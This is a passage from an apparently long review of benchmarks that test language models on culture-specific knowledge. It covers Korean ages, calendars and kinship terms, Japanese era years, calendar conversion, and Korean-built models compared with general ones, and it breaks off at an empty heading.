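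But the wedding question only requires counting to four. A model that judges each gift correctly 80% of the time will judge all four correctly only 41% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Two opposite mistakes can cancel out, which would raise the score somewhat. Even so, a model with fairly good knowledge and perfect arithmetic could do badly on this template because the question needs four facts instead of one.

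### Everyday problems in 51 regions

*CulturALL* (Lin, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,610 questions about everyday situations, in 14 languages and from 51 countries and regions. In one Chinese example, the model has to work out which festival falls in late August, recall its customs and the meanings of different flowers, and combine these to give advice.

Native speakers wrote only some of this material. GPT-4o drafted other questions from existing datasets and from posts on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media app, and annotators then checked them. For Korean, Japanese, Spanish and English, the annotators were Chinese people who had studied the language for eight to twenty years. Japanese was among the hardest languages for the models, but we can't tell whether that reflects Japanese culture or how the questions were written.

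The researchers also made the test hard. If at least two of three models solved a draft question, annotators tried to make it harder, for example by replacing Hong Kong with one of its lesser-known hiking trails. The final version leaves out every question that all 15 tested configurations answered correctly.

Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search scored highest, at 44.5%. Without search it scored 37.9%, close to GPT-5 at 37.6%, while the best open model scored 23.7%. The gain from search suggests that missing facts caused some of Gemini's errors. The Qwen models gained almost nothing from search, and Lin and colleagues suggest that the models' training had not prepared them to use the results.

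Lin and colleagues also gave Gemini with search an English translation of every question, and its score fell by 8.1 points to 36.4%. Translation had the opposite effect on MultiNRC's mathematics questions. They suggest that a question's original language reflects its cultural context, which translation weakens.

A more specific explanation is that some questions may have lost a necessary fact when they were translated into English. Real users seldom mention which country they are in, so Lin and colleagues had the writers leave out explicit hints and let the model infer the country from the language and other details. A question in Chinese about flowers in late August is probably about China, but the same question in English could be about anywhere. Adding the name of the country to the English versions would show how much of the 8.1 points this explains.

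Gemini 2.5 Pro took all three tests, so their results can be compared directly. In English, it scored 0.3 points higher on MultiNRC's translated problems, 0.8 points lower on Macaron's multiple-choice questions and 8.1 points lower on CulturALL. Because the model was nearly the same each time, most of the variation must come from the tests and their translations. Macaron's templates often name the country. People translated Macaron and MultiNRC, while GPT-4o translated CulturALL.

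### Whether longer reasoning helps

Models usually solve more mathematics problems when they write longer traces. *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* tested whether this also holds for questions about culture, using the s1 models, whose training examples came from science and mathematics. The researchers varied the maximum trace length from 500 to 8,000 tokens. On Global-MMLU, longer traces improved accuracy by 11.5 points in science and mathematics but by only 3.2 in business, the subject with the next-largest gain. In medicine, accuracy rose from 73.0% at 500 tokens to 73.8% at 4,000, then fell to 71.0% at 8,000. That drop is only about seven answers out of 250, so it may be due to chance.

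Longer traces did not help on two tests of cultural common sense. Accuracy did not improve on COPAL-ID, the Indonesian test of cause and effect, and it fell substantially on FORK, a set of questions about food customs around the world. FORK is in English, so the model's command of the language can't be the cause. The s1 models still did better on both tests than the Qwen models they came from, so the training in reasoning had helped.

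One possible reason is that a longer trace gives a model more chances to abandon a correct answer. *BrainBench* (2026), a test of general common sense, gives this explanation for why extended thinking made models worse at some trick questions. Extended thinking did help them recognise what people meant in social situations.

The newer tests allow similar comparisons for more capable models. Each row of this table compares the same model with less and more reasoning.

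| Test | Model | Less reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CulturALL | GPT-5 | 37.2% | 37.6% |
| CulturALL | Claude Opus 4 | 36.5% | 36.7% |
| CulturALL | Gemini 2.5 Pro, with search | 39.3% | 44.5% |
| MultiNRC | o3 | 44.5% | 45.5% |
| MultiNRC | Claude Opus 4 | 29.0% | 33.9% |
| Macaron | Gemini 3 Flash | 83.9% | 86.5% |
| Macaron | DeepSeek v3.1 | 68.6% | 75.1% |
| Macaron | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.7% | 71.2% |

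More reasoning helped in seven of the eight comparisons, although in two of them the gain was less than half a point. The exception came from Gemini 2.5 Flash. With reasoning, its scores fell by 10.1 points on the English multiple-choice questions and 14.3 on the local ones, but rose on the true-or-false statements in both. If reasoning had damaged its use of cultural knowledge, it should have done worse on both kinds of question, so the multiple-choice format is the more likely cause. The harm that longer traces did to s1 on FORK therefore doesn't seem to be typical of newer models.

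Reasoning can also reduce the gap between languages. With reasoning, DeepSeek v3.1 gained 2.2 points on Macaron's English multiple-choice questions and 7.2 on the local-language ones, which cut its gap from 5.6 points to 0.6. But the gap grew slightly on the true-or-false statements.

The gains on CulturALL may be small because the models lacked the necessary facts, and thinking for longer can't supply a fact that a model never learned. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) found that turning on reasoning made a negligible difference when Qwen3 models answered questions that mostly required recall, regardless of difficulty. *MSQA* (2026), which uses 1,064 factual questions from 11 language groups, similarly concluded that closing cultural gaps takes more than standard techniques applied when the model answers.

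Reasoning seems to help more once a model has the relevant information. *Reasoning Shapes Alignment* (2025) compared DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter distilled model with an ordinary Qwen2.5 model of the same size on questions about cultural values. The reasoning model did worse at first but improved significantly when the researchers supplied descriptions of the culture's norms.

The CulturALL results fit this pattern. More reasoning barely helped GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, which had no web search, but it raised the score of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did, by 5.2 points. Lin and colleagues did not test whether more reasoning helps Gemini without search, so the difference may come from the models rather than search.

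## Calendars, traditional ages and kinship terms

Questions about culture are often hard to mark because native speakers can disagree, for example about which gifts suit a wedding. Calendars, traditional ages and kinship terms mostly avoid this problem because they follow fixed rules. A program can therefore generate new questions and work out the answers step by step.

The rules are also simple enough that any model good at school mathematics could apply them if it had learned them. When such a model gets a question wrong, it probably hasn't learned the rule or didn't recognize that it applied. These questions therefore help separate reasoning, which transfers well between languages, from local knowledge, which transfers less well.

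### Three ages for one person

South Koreans have long had three ways of counting age. Park (2023), in *Koreans Becoming Younger*, describes them for the Law Library of Congress:

- **International age** starts at zero and goes up on each birthday.
- **Calendar age** is the current year minus the year of birth.
- **Korean age** is one more than calendar age, because a baby is one at birth and everyone gains a year on New Year's Day.

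The footballer Son Heung-min, born on 8 July 1992, was 30, 31 or 32 on 1 January 2023, depending on how age is counted. A baby born on 31 December turns two the next day by Korean age.

International age has been the standard in South Korean civil and administrative law since 28 June 2023. The change had a limited effect, since international age already applied to voting and driving, and Park notes that some laws still use calendar age, including one on military service and another on alcohol and tobacco. KSL NewsRadio reported that people can buy alcohol from the start of the year in which they turn 19, and that many South Koreans would probably keep using Korean age in daily life.

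Suppose a woman born on 10 December 2007 wants to buy beer in Seoul on 1 March 2026. Her international age is 18, her calendar age is 19 and her Korean age is 20. She can buy it because the alcohol law uses calendar age. The subtraction is easy, but a model that had learned only that South Korea "switched to international age" would wrongly conclude that she can't.

### Holidays and zodiac signs

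*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (Son, Ko and Choi, 2025) turns such rules into a benchmark called HRMCR, with 50 questions about dates and 50 about zodiac signs. A program generated all the questions and wrote out their solutions. The researchers published the questions but kept the program private so they could replace the questions if developers trained models on them.

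In one date question, the narrator hears someone say on Foundation Day in 1993 that the day before yesterday was their birthday. The question asks for the lunar date three days after that birthday. The solution has these steps:

1. Foundation Day, which celebrates the legendary founding of the first Korean kingdom, is on 3 October.
2. The Korean word *geuje* means "the day before yesterday", so the birthday was 1 October 1993.
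3. Three days later is 4 October.
4. In the lunar calendar, that is the 19th day of the eighth month, or lunar 19 August.

Simple arithmetic isn't enough for the last step, because lunar months follow the moon and some years have an extra month. A model working without a calendar program has to recall a known date to count from, such as 30 September for that year's Chuseok, the harvest festival on the 15th day of the eighth lunar month. Even a question with a fixed rule can therefore depend on recall.

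The zodiac questions are longer. In the published example, the narrator was born on 10 December 2000 and is celebrating a 25th birthday with two guests, A and B. A is three years ahead of the narrator at university, was "early-born" and passed the entrance exam on the third attempt. B and the narrator are three years apart in age. B always speaks informally to younger people but replies to A in polite speech. The task is to name B's zodiac animal.

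1. The narrator is 25 by Korean age, so the year is 2024.
2. Being three years ahead at university would make A 28. Early-born children started school with those born the year before, so A is a year younger than that. The two extra attempts at the exam add two years, which makes A 29.
3. B speaks politely to A, so A is not younger than B, and B is at most 29.
4. B is three years younger or older than the narrator, so B is 22 or 28. Both are possible.
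5. Korean age starts at one, so B was born in 2024 − 22 + 1 = 2003 or 2024 − 28 + 1 = 1997.
6. The animals repeat every 12 years. 2003 was a year of the sheep and 1997 a year of the ox.

A model that forgets the added year in step 5 gets 2002 and 1996, and answers horse or rat.

However, a model can also solve this question without knowing about Korean age. Someone three years younger or older than a person born in 2000 was presumably born in 2003 or 1997. Reading "25th birthday" in the international sense moves the party to 10 December 2025 but gives the same two birth years, unless B's birthday falls after that date in December. The mistake with the horse and the rat comes from taking the year 2024 from Korean age and then subtracting as if the ages were international. A correct answer is therefore only weak evidence that a model knows how Koreans count age.

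The table shows the percentage of questions that some of the models answered correctly. These models all date from 2024, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest.

| Model | Average | Zodiac signs | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 45% | 56% | 34% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 32% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23% | 14% | 32% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21% | 8% | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 12% | 18% | 6% |
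| Qwen2.5-72B | 12% | 20% | 4% |

OpenAI's o1, the only reasoning model in the table, led mostly because of its scores on the zodiac questions. It did no better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on dates. That would make sense if the lunar conversion was the main obstacle, since a longer trace helps a model keep track of clues about A and B but doesn't supply the date a lunar month began. However, small differences mean little with only 50 questions of each type. GPT-4o also graded all the answers, including its own, although it had the correct solutions to compare them with.

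### How small errors add up

Models trained with fewer than about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations scored close to zero on HRMCR, and scores rose sharply above that level. Researchers often call such a jump "emergence", meaning larger models have an ability that smaller ones lack.

Son and colleagues doubt that any new ability appeared. They measured how often each model got each step right and fitted a straight line to the smaller models' results. The line correctly predicted the larger models' accuracy on every step except the last, which for the zodiac questions is a simple division.

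They suggest that errors accumulate instead, as in the earlier question about wedding gifts. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will answer 21% (0.8⁷) of seven-step questions correctly. At 95% per step, it will answer 70% correctly, so a 15-point improvement per step more than triples the final score. At 50% per step, the score would be under 1%, which is hard to distinguish from no ability.

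If every zodiac question took seven steps, GPT-4o's 32% would correspond to about 85% accuracy per step, which makes a low score on a long problem look less alarming. But real steps are not equally difficult, and errors don't always occur at random. A model that always forgot the added year would fail every question that depended on it, even if it got every other step right. One sentence in the prompt can fix a missing rule like this, whereas scattered slips call for more careful reasoning. Both kinds of error can produce the same overall score, so the step-by-step solutions are the most useful part of the benchmark.

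### Japanese eras

Japan's traditional calendar numbers years from the start of each emperor's era. The Heisei era began in 1989 and the Reiwa era on 1 May 2019, so 2018 was Heisei 30 and 2020 was Reiwa 2. The year 2019 was Heisei 31 up to 30 April and Reiwa 1 after that. Official documents, including driving licences, use these dates.

A model can convert a Japanese era year to a Western year just by adding 1988 to a Heisei year or 2018 to a Reiwa year. But it can't work out when an era began, because that depends on when one emperor's reign ended and the next began.

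*Can Language Models Handle a Non-Gregorian Calendar?* (Sasaki, Kamoda et al., 2025) tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3 and nine small open models on three tasks. Five of the small models were built mainly for Japanese.

- **Conversion:** give the era year for a Western year, or the reverse. For example, 1992 is Heisei 4.
- **Arithmetic:** give the date ten years after a date near the end of an era. For example, ten years after 19 September, Heisei 27 is 19 September, Reiwa 7.
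- **Birth years:** complete a sentence about when a well-known Japanese person was born. For example, the figure skater Mao Asada was born in Heisei 2.

GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3 and the Japanese models were almost perfect at conversion but much less reliable at arithmetic. Even DeepSeek V3 had trouble with the changes from Meiji to Taisho in 1912 and from Taisho to Showa in 1926.

One common mistake was to answer "Heisei 37" when asked for the date ten years after Heisei 27. The addition is right, but the era ended in its 31st year, so the result has to be converted to the next era. Heisei 37 would be 1988 + 37 = 2025, which is Reiwa 7. Japanese government plans from before 2019 do use "Heisei 37" for 2025, because nobody then knew when the era would end. The expression may therefore appear in some models' training text.

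Another mistake arises because 2019 was both Heisei 31 and Reiwa 1. A model that takes Reiwa 1 to be the year after Heisei 31 will be one year out and answer Reiwa 6 instead of Reiwa 7. More lenient marking showed that most of the difference between the English and Japanese models came from such cases.

In the arithmetic questions, the models seem to have failed to combine steps that they could do separately. To find the year ten years after Taisho 14, a model can convert it to 1925, add ten and convert 1935 to Showa 10. DeepSeek V3 could do both conversions, and adding ten is easy. But the example sentences in the prompts went straight from question to answer, which encouraged the models to answer without writing out the steps. Kim and colleagues similarly found that models answering two-step questions in English and other languages often failed to connect two facts that they could recall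 separately. The failure with eras is therefore not necessarily specific to Japanese culture.

In the birth-year task, every model did better with Western years than with era years. Some answered with a Western year even after three examples that used eras, especially for people born more recently. When they got a person's era birth year right, some Japanese models also gave the correct Western year more than 80% of the time, while others did so only about half the time. The models were so good at conversion that their two answers should have agreed more often if they had stored one birth date and converted it as needed. Some seem to have learned the two forms as separate facts.

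### Does accuracy depend on how often a year is mentioned?

To investigate the errors, Sasaki and colleagues counted how often era years from Meiji 1 to Reiwa 11 appeared in the training text of llm-jp-3-13b, the only Japanese model in the study whose training text is public. They then averaged the counts for each era. The model's accuracy at arithmetic across a change of era correlated at 0.996 with the frequency of the later era's years, but at only 0.51 with that of the earlier era's years. They conclude that the model probably did badly because the later era's years were too rare in its training text.

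This is plausible, but the correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because it comes from one model and only four changes of era. The model also did better on the two most recent changes, so anything more common in recent text could produce a similar pattern. A stronger test would be to train copies of a model on text with more or fewer mentions of each era, as Gaber and colleagues did with invented facts.

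If the model's accuracy does depend on how often it has seen the dates, it is probably recalling them instead of applying the conversion rule. Someone who knows that Showa began in 1926 can work out Showa 10 as easily as Showa 60, without having seen either date. Writing out the steps might change this, since it would let the model use the rule explicitly.

The same analysis explains the birth-year results less well. Era years were not more common in the eras where accuracy was higher, so the researchers used a ratio, which they define as mentions of Western years divided by mentions of era years. They report a correlation of 0.94 between this ratio and accuracy, and take it as evidence that a shortage of era years causes errors. But a positive correlation would mean that the model did better where era years were relatively scarce, so either the definition or the explanation must be wrong.

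### Converting dates between six calendars

Other calendars are harder to convert than Japan's, which uses the same months and days as the Gregorian (Western) calendar. *SPAN* (Miao, Fu and Wei, 2026) tested conversion between the Gregorian calendar and five others: the Chinese lunar, Islamic, Hebrew, Persian and Shaka calendars, the last of which is India's official national calendar.

A typical question gives today's date in one calendar and asks for the date seven days ago in another. Some questions start from a festival instead, and some ask whether a given date is correct. The researchers set "today" to 1 July in every fifth year from 1960 to 2060, which produced 37,380 questions. The table shows average accuracy on all questions and on those that ask for a date.

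| Model | All questions | Questions asking for a date |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 50.6% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48.4% | 39.7% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 41.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 28.7% | 10.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24.4% | 13.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11.9% | 6.3% |

The overall average is 34.5%, but the questions that ask for a date are a better measure of ability. The correct answer to every yes-or-no question is "yes", so a model that always answered "yes" would get them all right. Without the yes-or-no questions, the average falls to about 25%.

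Accuracy fell sharply for dates in the future. The models were also 4 to 17 points better at converting from the Gregorian calendar than to it. Miao and colleagues suggest this is because most text on the web starts from Gregorian dates. Most models also did better when the question named a festival, perhaps because people often write about when festivals fall. All this fits the idea that the models were partly recalling dates, as llm-jp-3-13b seemed to do with Japanese eras, since a model that could reliably do the whole calculation would do about as well for 2060 as for 2000.

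More reasoning helped, but the reasoning model o1 still scored only 59.3%. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by less than a percentage point, to 43.7%.

The researchers then gave GPT-4o a calendar function that takes a date, or a festival and a year, and returns the matching date in all six calendars. GPT-4o writes a short program that calls the function, then turns the program's output into an answer. This raised accuracy to 95.31%. Most of the remaining errors came from programs that failed to run or contained small mistakes.

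### What a calendar tool leaves to the model

That score shows that GPT-4o can turn a clearly worded question into a correct program. It doesn't measure whether the model knows the calendars, because the function contains all the conversions and festival dates. Miao and colleagues leave improving the models' own reasoning about calendars to future work.

The benchmark also used the same function to produce its correct answers, so the function's output was bound to match them. In practice, more than one answer can be right. For example, an Islamic month can begin on different days in different countries, because some countries wait until someone has seen the new moon.

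The prompt was also detailed. An extended version of the paper, *SPAN* (2025), shows that it lists festival names and includes worked examples. Every question states which calendars to use, but real users rarely do. A Korean who mentions that her grandmother's birthday is on 19 August may mean the lunar date, and a model that doesn't account for this possibility won't use the function.

A calendar function would do the lunar conversion in the HRMCR question about Foundation Day, which is the hardest step to do from memory. The model would still have to interpret *geuje* and, if the function didn't include Korean holidays, recall the date of Foundation Day. A calculator would be almost no help with the question about buying beer, because the model has to identify which of the three ages the law uses.

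For a model that can run code, the remaining difficulty is therefore mostly in recognizing that a local rule applies and choosing the right one. None of these benchmarks tests this thoroughly, because they usually specify which calendar or system to use, or use the same one throughout.

### Korean rules in 2026

Newer models are much better at applying such rules without a tool. As well as the matched English and Korean puzzles described earlier, Choi and colleagues wrote four types of puzzle about Korean traditions for NOLLI. Three of them involve rules:

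- **Saju** puzzles use the traditional system that describes the year, month, day and hour of a person's birth.
- **Time** puzzles ask for a date, often after a calculation with the traditional 60-day cycle.
- **Unit** puzzles ask the model to convert and add quantities in traditional measures.

The 60-day cycle combines a list of ten names, called stems, with a list of twelve, called branches. Both lists advance by one each day, so the same pair returns after 60 days. The hours of the day have pairs too. One puzzle gives the day as *imja* and the time of birth as 13:00, and asks for the pair that describes the hour. It names the traditional rule to use but doesn't explain it. The solution is:

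1. The stem of the day is *im*. According to the rule, the first two-hour period of such a day has the stem *gyeong*.
2. The period that starts at 13:00 is the eighth of the day, and its branch is *mi*.
3. Counting from *gyeong* as the first, and starting again at the top of the list after the tenth stem, the eighth stem is *jeong*.
4. The answer is *jeongmi*.

A model that knows the rule and the two lists only has to count. The fourth type of puzzle asks for a Korean kinship term. The table compares the scores of three leading models and one cheaper model on the rule puzzles with their scores on the matched puzzles in Korean. The scores for the rule puzzles are calculated from the averages and differences that the researchers report.

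| Model | Matched puzzles in Korean | Rule puzzles | Kinship |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82.3% | 93.9% | 45.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77.4% | 81.8% | 63.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 73.7% | 67.1% | 69.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 44.5% | 55.1% | 20.3% |

GPT-5.5 scored 11.6 points higher on the rule puzzles than on matched ordinary logic puzzles in Korean, so it has no general difficulty with Korean traditions that follow a rule. Other models did worse on the rule puzzles than on the matched ones, including all three sizes of Qwen3.5, which scored 13 to 16 points lower.

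A low score on the rule puzzles doesn't always mean that a model lacks knowledge of Korea. The unit puzzles supply the conversion table, with made-up values, so they test only arithmetic. The hardest require adding 26 quantities. Gemini 3.1 solved about 28% of the unit puzzles but roughly 86% of the other two types, so its weakness comes mostly from long sums.

### Naming a relative

The kinship puzzles produced a very different ranking. GPT-5.5 was the best of the 15 models overall, but it was well behind Gemini 3.1 at naming relatives, by more than chance would explain. All 12 models in the comparison did worse on kinship than on the matched Korean puzzles, and the drop was no smaller for stronger models.

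Each puzzle is a conversation about a family photograph. The speakers mention who is whose brother, wife or son, and talk about other things in between. The model has to work out how one person is related to the narrator and choose the correct term from a list of 26, without any explanation of the terms in the prompt. In one example the answer is *sisukmo*, the wife of the husband's father's younger brother.

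A wrong answer could therefore mean that the model lost track of the people in the photograph or that it didn't know the word. Comparing results on easy and hard puzzles doesn't show which, because the puzzles differ in several ways at once. Easy puzzles have chains of four or five relationships and about 15 irrelevant remarks. Hard ones have chains of only two or three relationships, but 112 irrelevant remarks and more terms that are easy to confuse, such as *baekbu* and *sukbu*, a father's elder and younger brothers.

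GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 seem to fail for different reasons. GPT-5.5's score fell from 68% on the easy puzzles to 33% on the hard ones, which would be expected if irrelevant remarks or similar words confused it. Claude Opus 4.8's score rose from 59% to 77%. Either kind of confusion should have lowered its score on the hard puzzles, so its main problem may be long chains.

Choi and colleagues say that these comparisons can't isolate cultural knowledge. The kinship puzzles also differ from the matched ones in length, number of possible answers and the kind of reasoning required. Kinship is their only task that tests Korean cultural vocabulary, so the result may not apply to other words.

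Using Gemini 3 Flash to set the difficulty may also matter. If Gemini models are unusually accurate on Korean kinship terms, this would have made the kinship puzzles harder than the others for non-Gemini models. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 51% on the kinship puzzles, more than GPT-5.5 scored.

### Is the weakness in rules or in vocabulary?

If the problem is vocabulary, models should also fail when the prompt states the relationship and they don't have to infer it. *Recognized but Not Produced* (Pardasani and Singh, 2026) tested this in Hindi, Tamil and Korean. It asked five open models to write a birthday greeting or a wedding invitation to a relative, such as "my father's elder brother", and checked whether the message contained the correct kinship term.

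The best model, GLM-5.1, used an accepted term in 72.3% of its messages, and the weakest, Llama 3.3 70B, did so in 24.2%. In Korean, the success rates calculated from the models' failure counts were 77% for GLM-5.1, 49% for Kimi K2.6, 42% for gpt-oss-120b and 0% for Llama. Llama wrote all its Korean messages in the Latin alphabet, so its score reflects a failure to use Korean script more than a gap in vocabulary.

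Two of the models also took a multiple-choice version, which showed that they had some knowledge of terms they failed to use in their messages. Across the three languages, gpt-oss-120b chose the right term 90.7% of the time but wrote it in only 36.0% of the matching messages. In Korean, the reported differences imply that both gpt-oss-120b and Llama chose correctly every time.

However, that version was easier. The wrong options were usually quite different relatives, so a model could often rule them out without knowing the exact term, and it didn't have to spell anything. The researchers therefore describe the result as a difference between two formats and do not claim that the models know all the words.

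The marking of the messages was probably too strict in places. The listed Korean term for a husband's sister is *sinui*, which people use when talking about her, but a woman talking to her would normally say *hyeongnim* or *agassi*, depending on whether the sister is older or younger than the husband. A model that wrote a natural greeting could therefore fail. Similarly, gpt-oss-120b called a maternal grandmother *halmeoni* (grandmother) instead of *oe-halmeoni* (maternal grandmother), but many Koreans do the same when speaking to her. Pardasani and Singh acknowledge that their lists may leave out valid terms and that nobody has checked a sample of the marking by hand.

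The marking could also be too lenient, because it accepted any message that contained the expected word. The Korean word for a maternal grandmother contains the word for a paternal one, so a model that gave the maternal word when the paternal one was expected would be marked correct. The reverse mistake would still be marked wrong.

*The Concrete-Arbitrary Gap* (Pashby, 2026) tests how models handle unfamiliar kinship words when given the definitions. It uses 500 family puzzles in English, each written in two versions. One version uses ordinary words such as "parent" and "sibling", and the other replaces them with invented words and defines each one. For example, if "wug" means that two people are siblings and "nuk" means that one is the other's parent, a model told that Julia and Ben are "wug" and that Ben is Eric's "nuk" should answer that Julia is Eric's aunt.

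The table shows accuracy when the models answered immediately, and when three of them could first write up to 512 tokens of reasoning.

| Model | Ordinary words | Invented words | Ordinary words, with reasoning | Invented words, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.6% | 29.0% | 83.6% | 84.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 96.8% | 70.2% | 99.8% | 98.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 98.2% | 86.2% | 99.6% | 99.8% |

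Without reasoning, the models did much worse when a puzzle used invented words and defined them than when it used familiar words. In one puzzle, Adam is married to Kevin, and Iris is Kevin's parent. Asked how Adam is related to Iris, all the models correctly answered "son-in-law" when the puzzle used ordinary words. With the invented words, most answered "husband", which describes Adam's relationship to Kevin. Some of Qwen's answers were wrong only in form, such as "grandchild" where the test required "grandson" or "granddaughter".

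With reasoning, the difference almost disappeared. These models could apply unfamiliar kinship words correctly as long as they had the definitions and could reason through the puzzles. But the puzzles were short and the invented words stood only for simple relationships, so the experiment doesn't show that a model could keep track of a long Korean conversation or handle 26 terms at once.

Missing or poorly learned vocabulary seems the more likely explanation for GPT-5.5's weakness. It applies Korean calendar rules very well and solves difficult logic puzzles in Korean, so it would be surprising if it couldn't follow a chain of two or three relatives. But the irrelevant remarks remain a serious alternative explanation. Adding a definition of each of the 26 terms to the NOLLI prompts, or asking for a description such as "my husband's father's younger brother's wife" instead of a term, would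 help to decide between the two. If GPT-5.5 then did as well as it does on the rule puzzles, the cause was vocabulary, and if it still failed, it was losing track of how the relatives are connected.

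## Models built for one language compared with general ones

GPT-5.5 handles traditional Korean dates well but often fails to give the right Korean term for a relative. A model made in Korea might have the opposite strengths. Several companies and institutes in Korea and Japan have built models chiefly for their own language, either from scratch or by training an existing model further on local text.

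### The builders' case

*Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model from the Korean company Upstage, argues that models perform worse in a language that has received no special attention and have blind spots about the culture of its speakers.

Other motives have little to do with test scores. Saito and colleagues mention the security risk of relying on a few foreign companies. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (Upstage Solar Team, 2026) describes frontier models as "a matter of national capability". The South Korean government agrees and backs a contest to develop one. In August 2026 it narrowed the contest to three teams, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut in national AI*).

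General models also split Korean text into more tokens than a model built for Korean does, and processing more tokens takes more computation. Upstage measured 5.40 bytes of ordinary Korean text per token for its own model, Solar Open 2, and 4.36 for Qwen3.5, the most efficient general model. A document that takes 1,000 tokens in Solar Open 2 would therefore take about 1,240 in Qwen3.5. Solar Open 2 would have this advantage even if it answered questions about Korea no better than its rivals.

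A model built for Korean can be trained mostly on English. More than 80% of Solar Open 2's training mix is English, a slightly higher share than in PaLM. The Upstage team compared this mix with the previous model's by training a 10-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens of each. The new mix gave better results on every group of tests, and Korean mathematics improved more than English mathematics. The two mixes differed in several ways, so the English text may not explain the gains. But a mostly English mix can evidently teach a model to do mathematics in Korean, and the Upstage team relies on this as much as developers of general models do.

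### Korean models on Korean puzzles

Models made in Korea did badly on NOLLI, the English and Korean puzzle benchmark. The table compares LG's EXAONE 4.0 and the first Solar Open with three general models. The last column shows the average score on the four types of puzzle about Korean traditions.

| Model | All puzzles | Matched, English | Matched, Korean | Korean traditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
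| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 83.4% | 82.3% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 44.4% | 58.3% | 53.5% | 33.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32.5% | 39.8% | 38.8% | 20.5% |
| EXAONE 4.0 (32B) | 25.1% | 30.9% | 30.2% | 17.8% |
| Solar Open (102B) | 14.1% | 14.7% | 17.4% | 15.9% |

EXAONE did as badly in English as in Korean, so it was weak at these puzzles in general. Solar Open did slightly better in Korean than in English. Unlike the Qwen3.5 models, it also scored 2.4 points higher on the Korean rule puzzles than on the matched Korean ones. It was therefore relatively good at Korean calendars and units, though its scores were low overall.

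This strength didn't extend to naming relatives. Solar Open solved about 4% of the kinship puzzles, based on the averages that Choi and colleagues report, which is close to the 3.8% expected from picking at random among the 26 terms. As with GPT-5.5, the model may not know the terms, or it may lose track of the conversation. Both Korean models also did poorly on Korean spelling. Neither solved any of the Korean ciphers, although EXAONE solved 35.7% of the English ones and Solar Open 21.3%.

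EXAONE's low scores may be due to its age. EXAONE 4.0 dates from 2025 and Qwen3.5 from 2026, and developers got better at training models to reason in between. Neither size nor the use of reasoning during the test can explain the scores, because Qwen3.5-9B beat EXAONE in every column with less than a third of the parameters, and Choi and colleagues turned reasoning on for EXAONE and off for Qwen3.5-9B.

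Solar Open's score of 14.7% on logic puzzles in English is harder to interpret, because Upstage reports that the same model scored 87.7% on the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Competition problems and logic puzzles require different skills, but the settings may also have put the model at a disadvantage, for example if it often reached the limit of 32,768 tokens before answering.

An older LG model, EXAONE 3.5 32B, did even worse on HRMCR, the benchmark of Korean dates and zodiac signs. It answered 1% of questions correctly, fewer than Qwen2.5-14B. Son and colleagues attribute the difference to training computation, because the Qwen model was trained on three times as many tokens. But computation also depends on the number of parameters, and the Qwen model has less than half as many. By this measure, its training took only about 1.3 times as much computation (14 × 3 = 42, against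 32). The content of the extra text, or the training that followed it, could matter more than the amount of computation.

EXAONE may have known something about Korean customs despite scoring 1%, because errors add up over the steps of these questions. Questions with fewer steps are a fairer test of what a model knows.

### Facts about Korea

Korean models have a clearer advantage on questions about a single fact. An early comparison, *KULTURE Bench* (Wang, Yeo and colleagues, 2024), tested four chatbots on idioms, poems and news about culture. Clova X, from the Korean company Naver, did best overall. It chose the right four-character idiom to fill a gap in a news article 69.12% of the time. GPT-4 was best at restoring a missing line to a poem, but succeeded only 45.7% of the time.

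*KoSimpleQA* (Ko, Chae and colleagues, 2025) introduces 938 questions with short answers, such as whose portrait is on the 50,000-won note. The questions cover history and modern life, including details of popular television shows. The table gives the share of questions that models of similar size answered correctly without reasoning.

| Parameters | Built for Korean | General |
|---|---|---|
| About 2 billion | Kanana 1.5: 14.6% | Qwen3: 1.6% |
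| 8 billion | Kanana 1.5: 27.7%; VARCO: 5.3% | Qwen3: 5.3%; Llama 3.1: 5.3% |
| 12–14 billion | HyperCLOVA X SEED: 31.6% | Gemma 3: 17.2%; Qwen3: 9.0% |
| 27–32 billion | EXAONE 4.0: 17.2% | Gemma 3: 28.3%; Qwen3: 10.5% |
| 70 billion | – | Llama 3.1: 15.6% |

Kanana, from the Korean company Kakao, answered questions about Korea far better than general models of its size, and its smallest version outscored a Qwen model 15 times as large. Ko and colleagues suggest that the Korean models were trained on a higher proportion of Korean text. Few developers publish the mix of languages in their training data, but this explanation seems likely and would fit the results on Japanese knowledge.

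However, focusing on Korean doesn't guarantee such a lead. EXAONE 4.0 did no better than a Gemma model less than half its size, and VARCO did no better than Llama. Ko and colleagues say that Gemma 3 27B lags behind smaller Korean models, but only HyperCLOVA X SEED beat it. Naver makes that model and employs several of the researchers. The researchers tested no frontier models, so the results don't show that a Korean model knows more about Korea than GPT-5.5 does.

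The advantage also depended on asking in Korean. When Ko and colleagues translated the questions into English, HyperCLOVA X SEED's score fell from 31.6% to 8.5%, while Qwen3-32B's rose from 10.5% to 14.5%. Much of the fall came from HyperCLOVA X SEED declining to answer 44.9% of the English questions. With reasoning turned on, it almost stopped declining and scored 15.3%, about level with Qwen3-32B at 14.9%. The same facts were evidently much harder for it to retrieve in English. This may not matter to a Korean company with Korean customers, but a foreign visitor asking about Korea in English would gain little from the specialised model.

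### Using the facts

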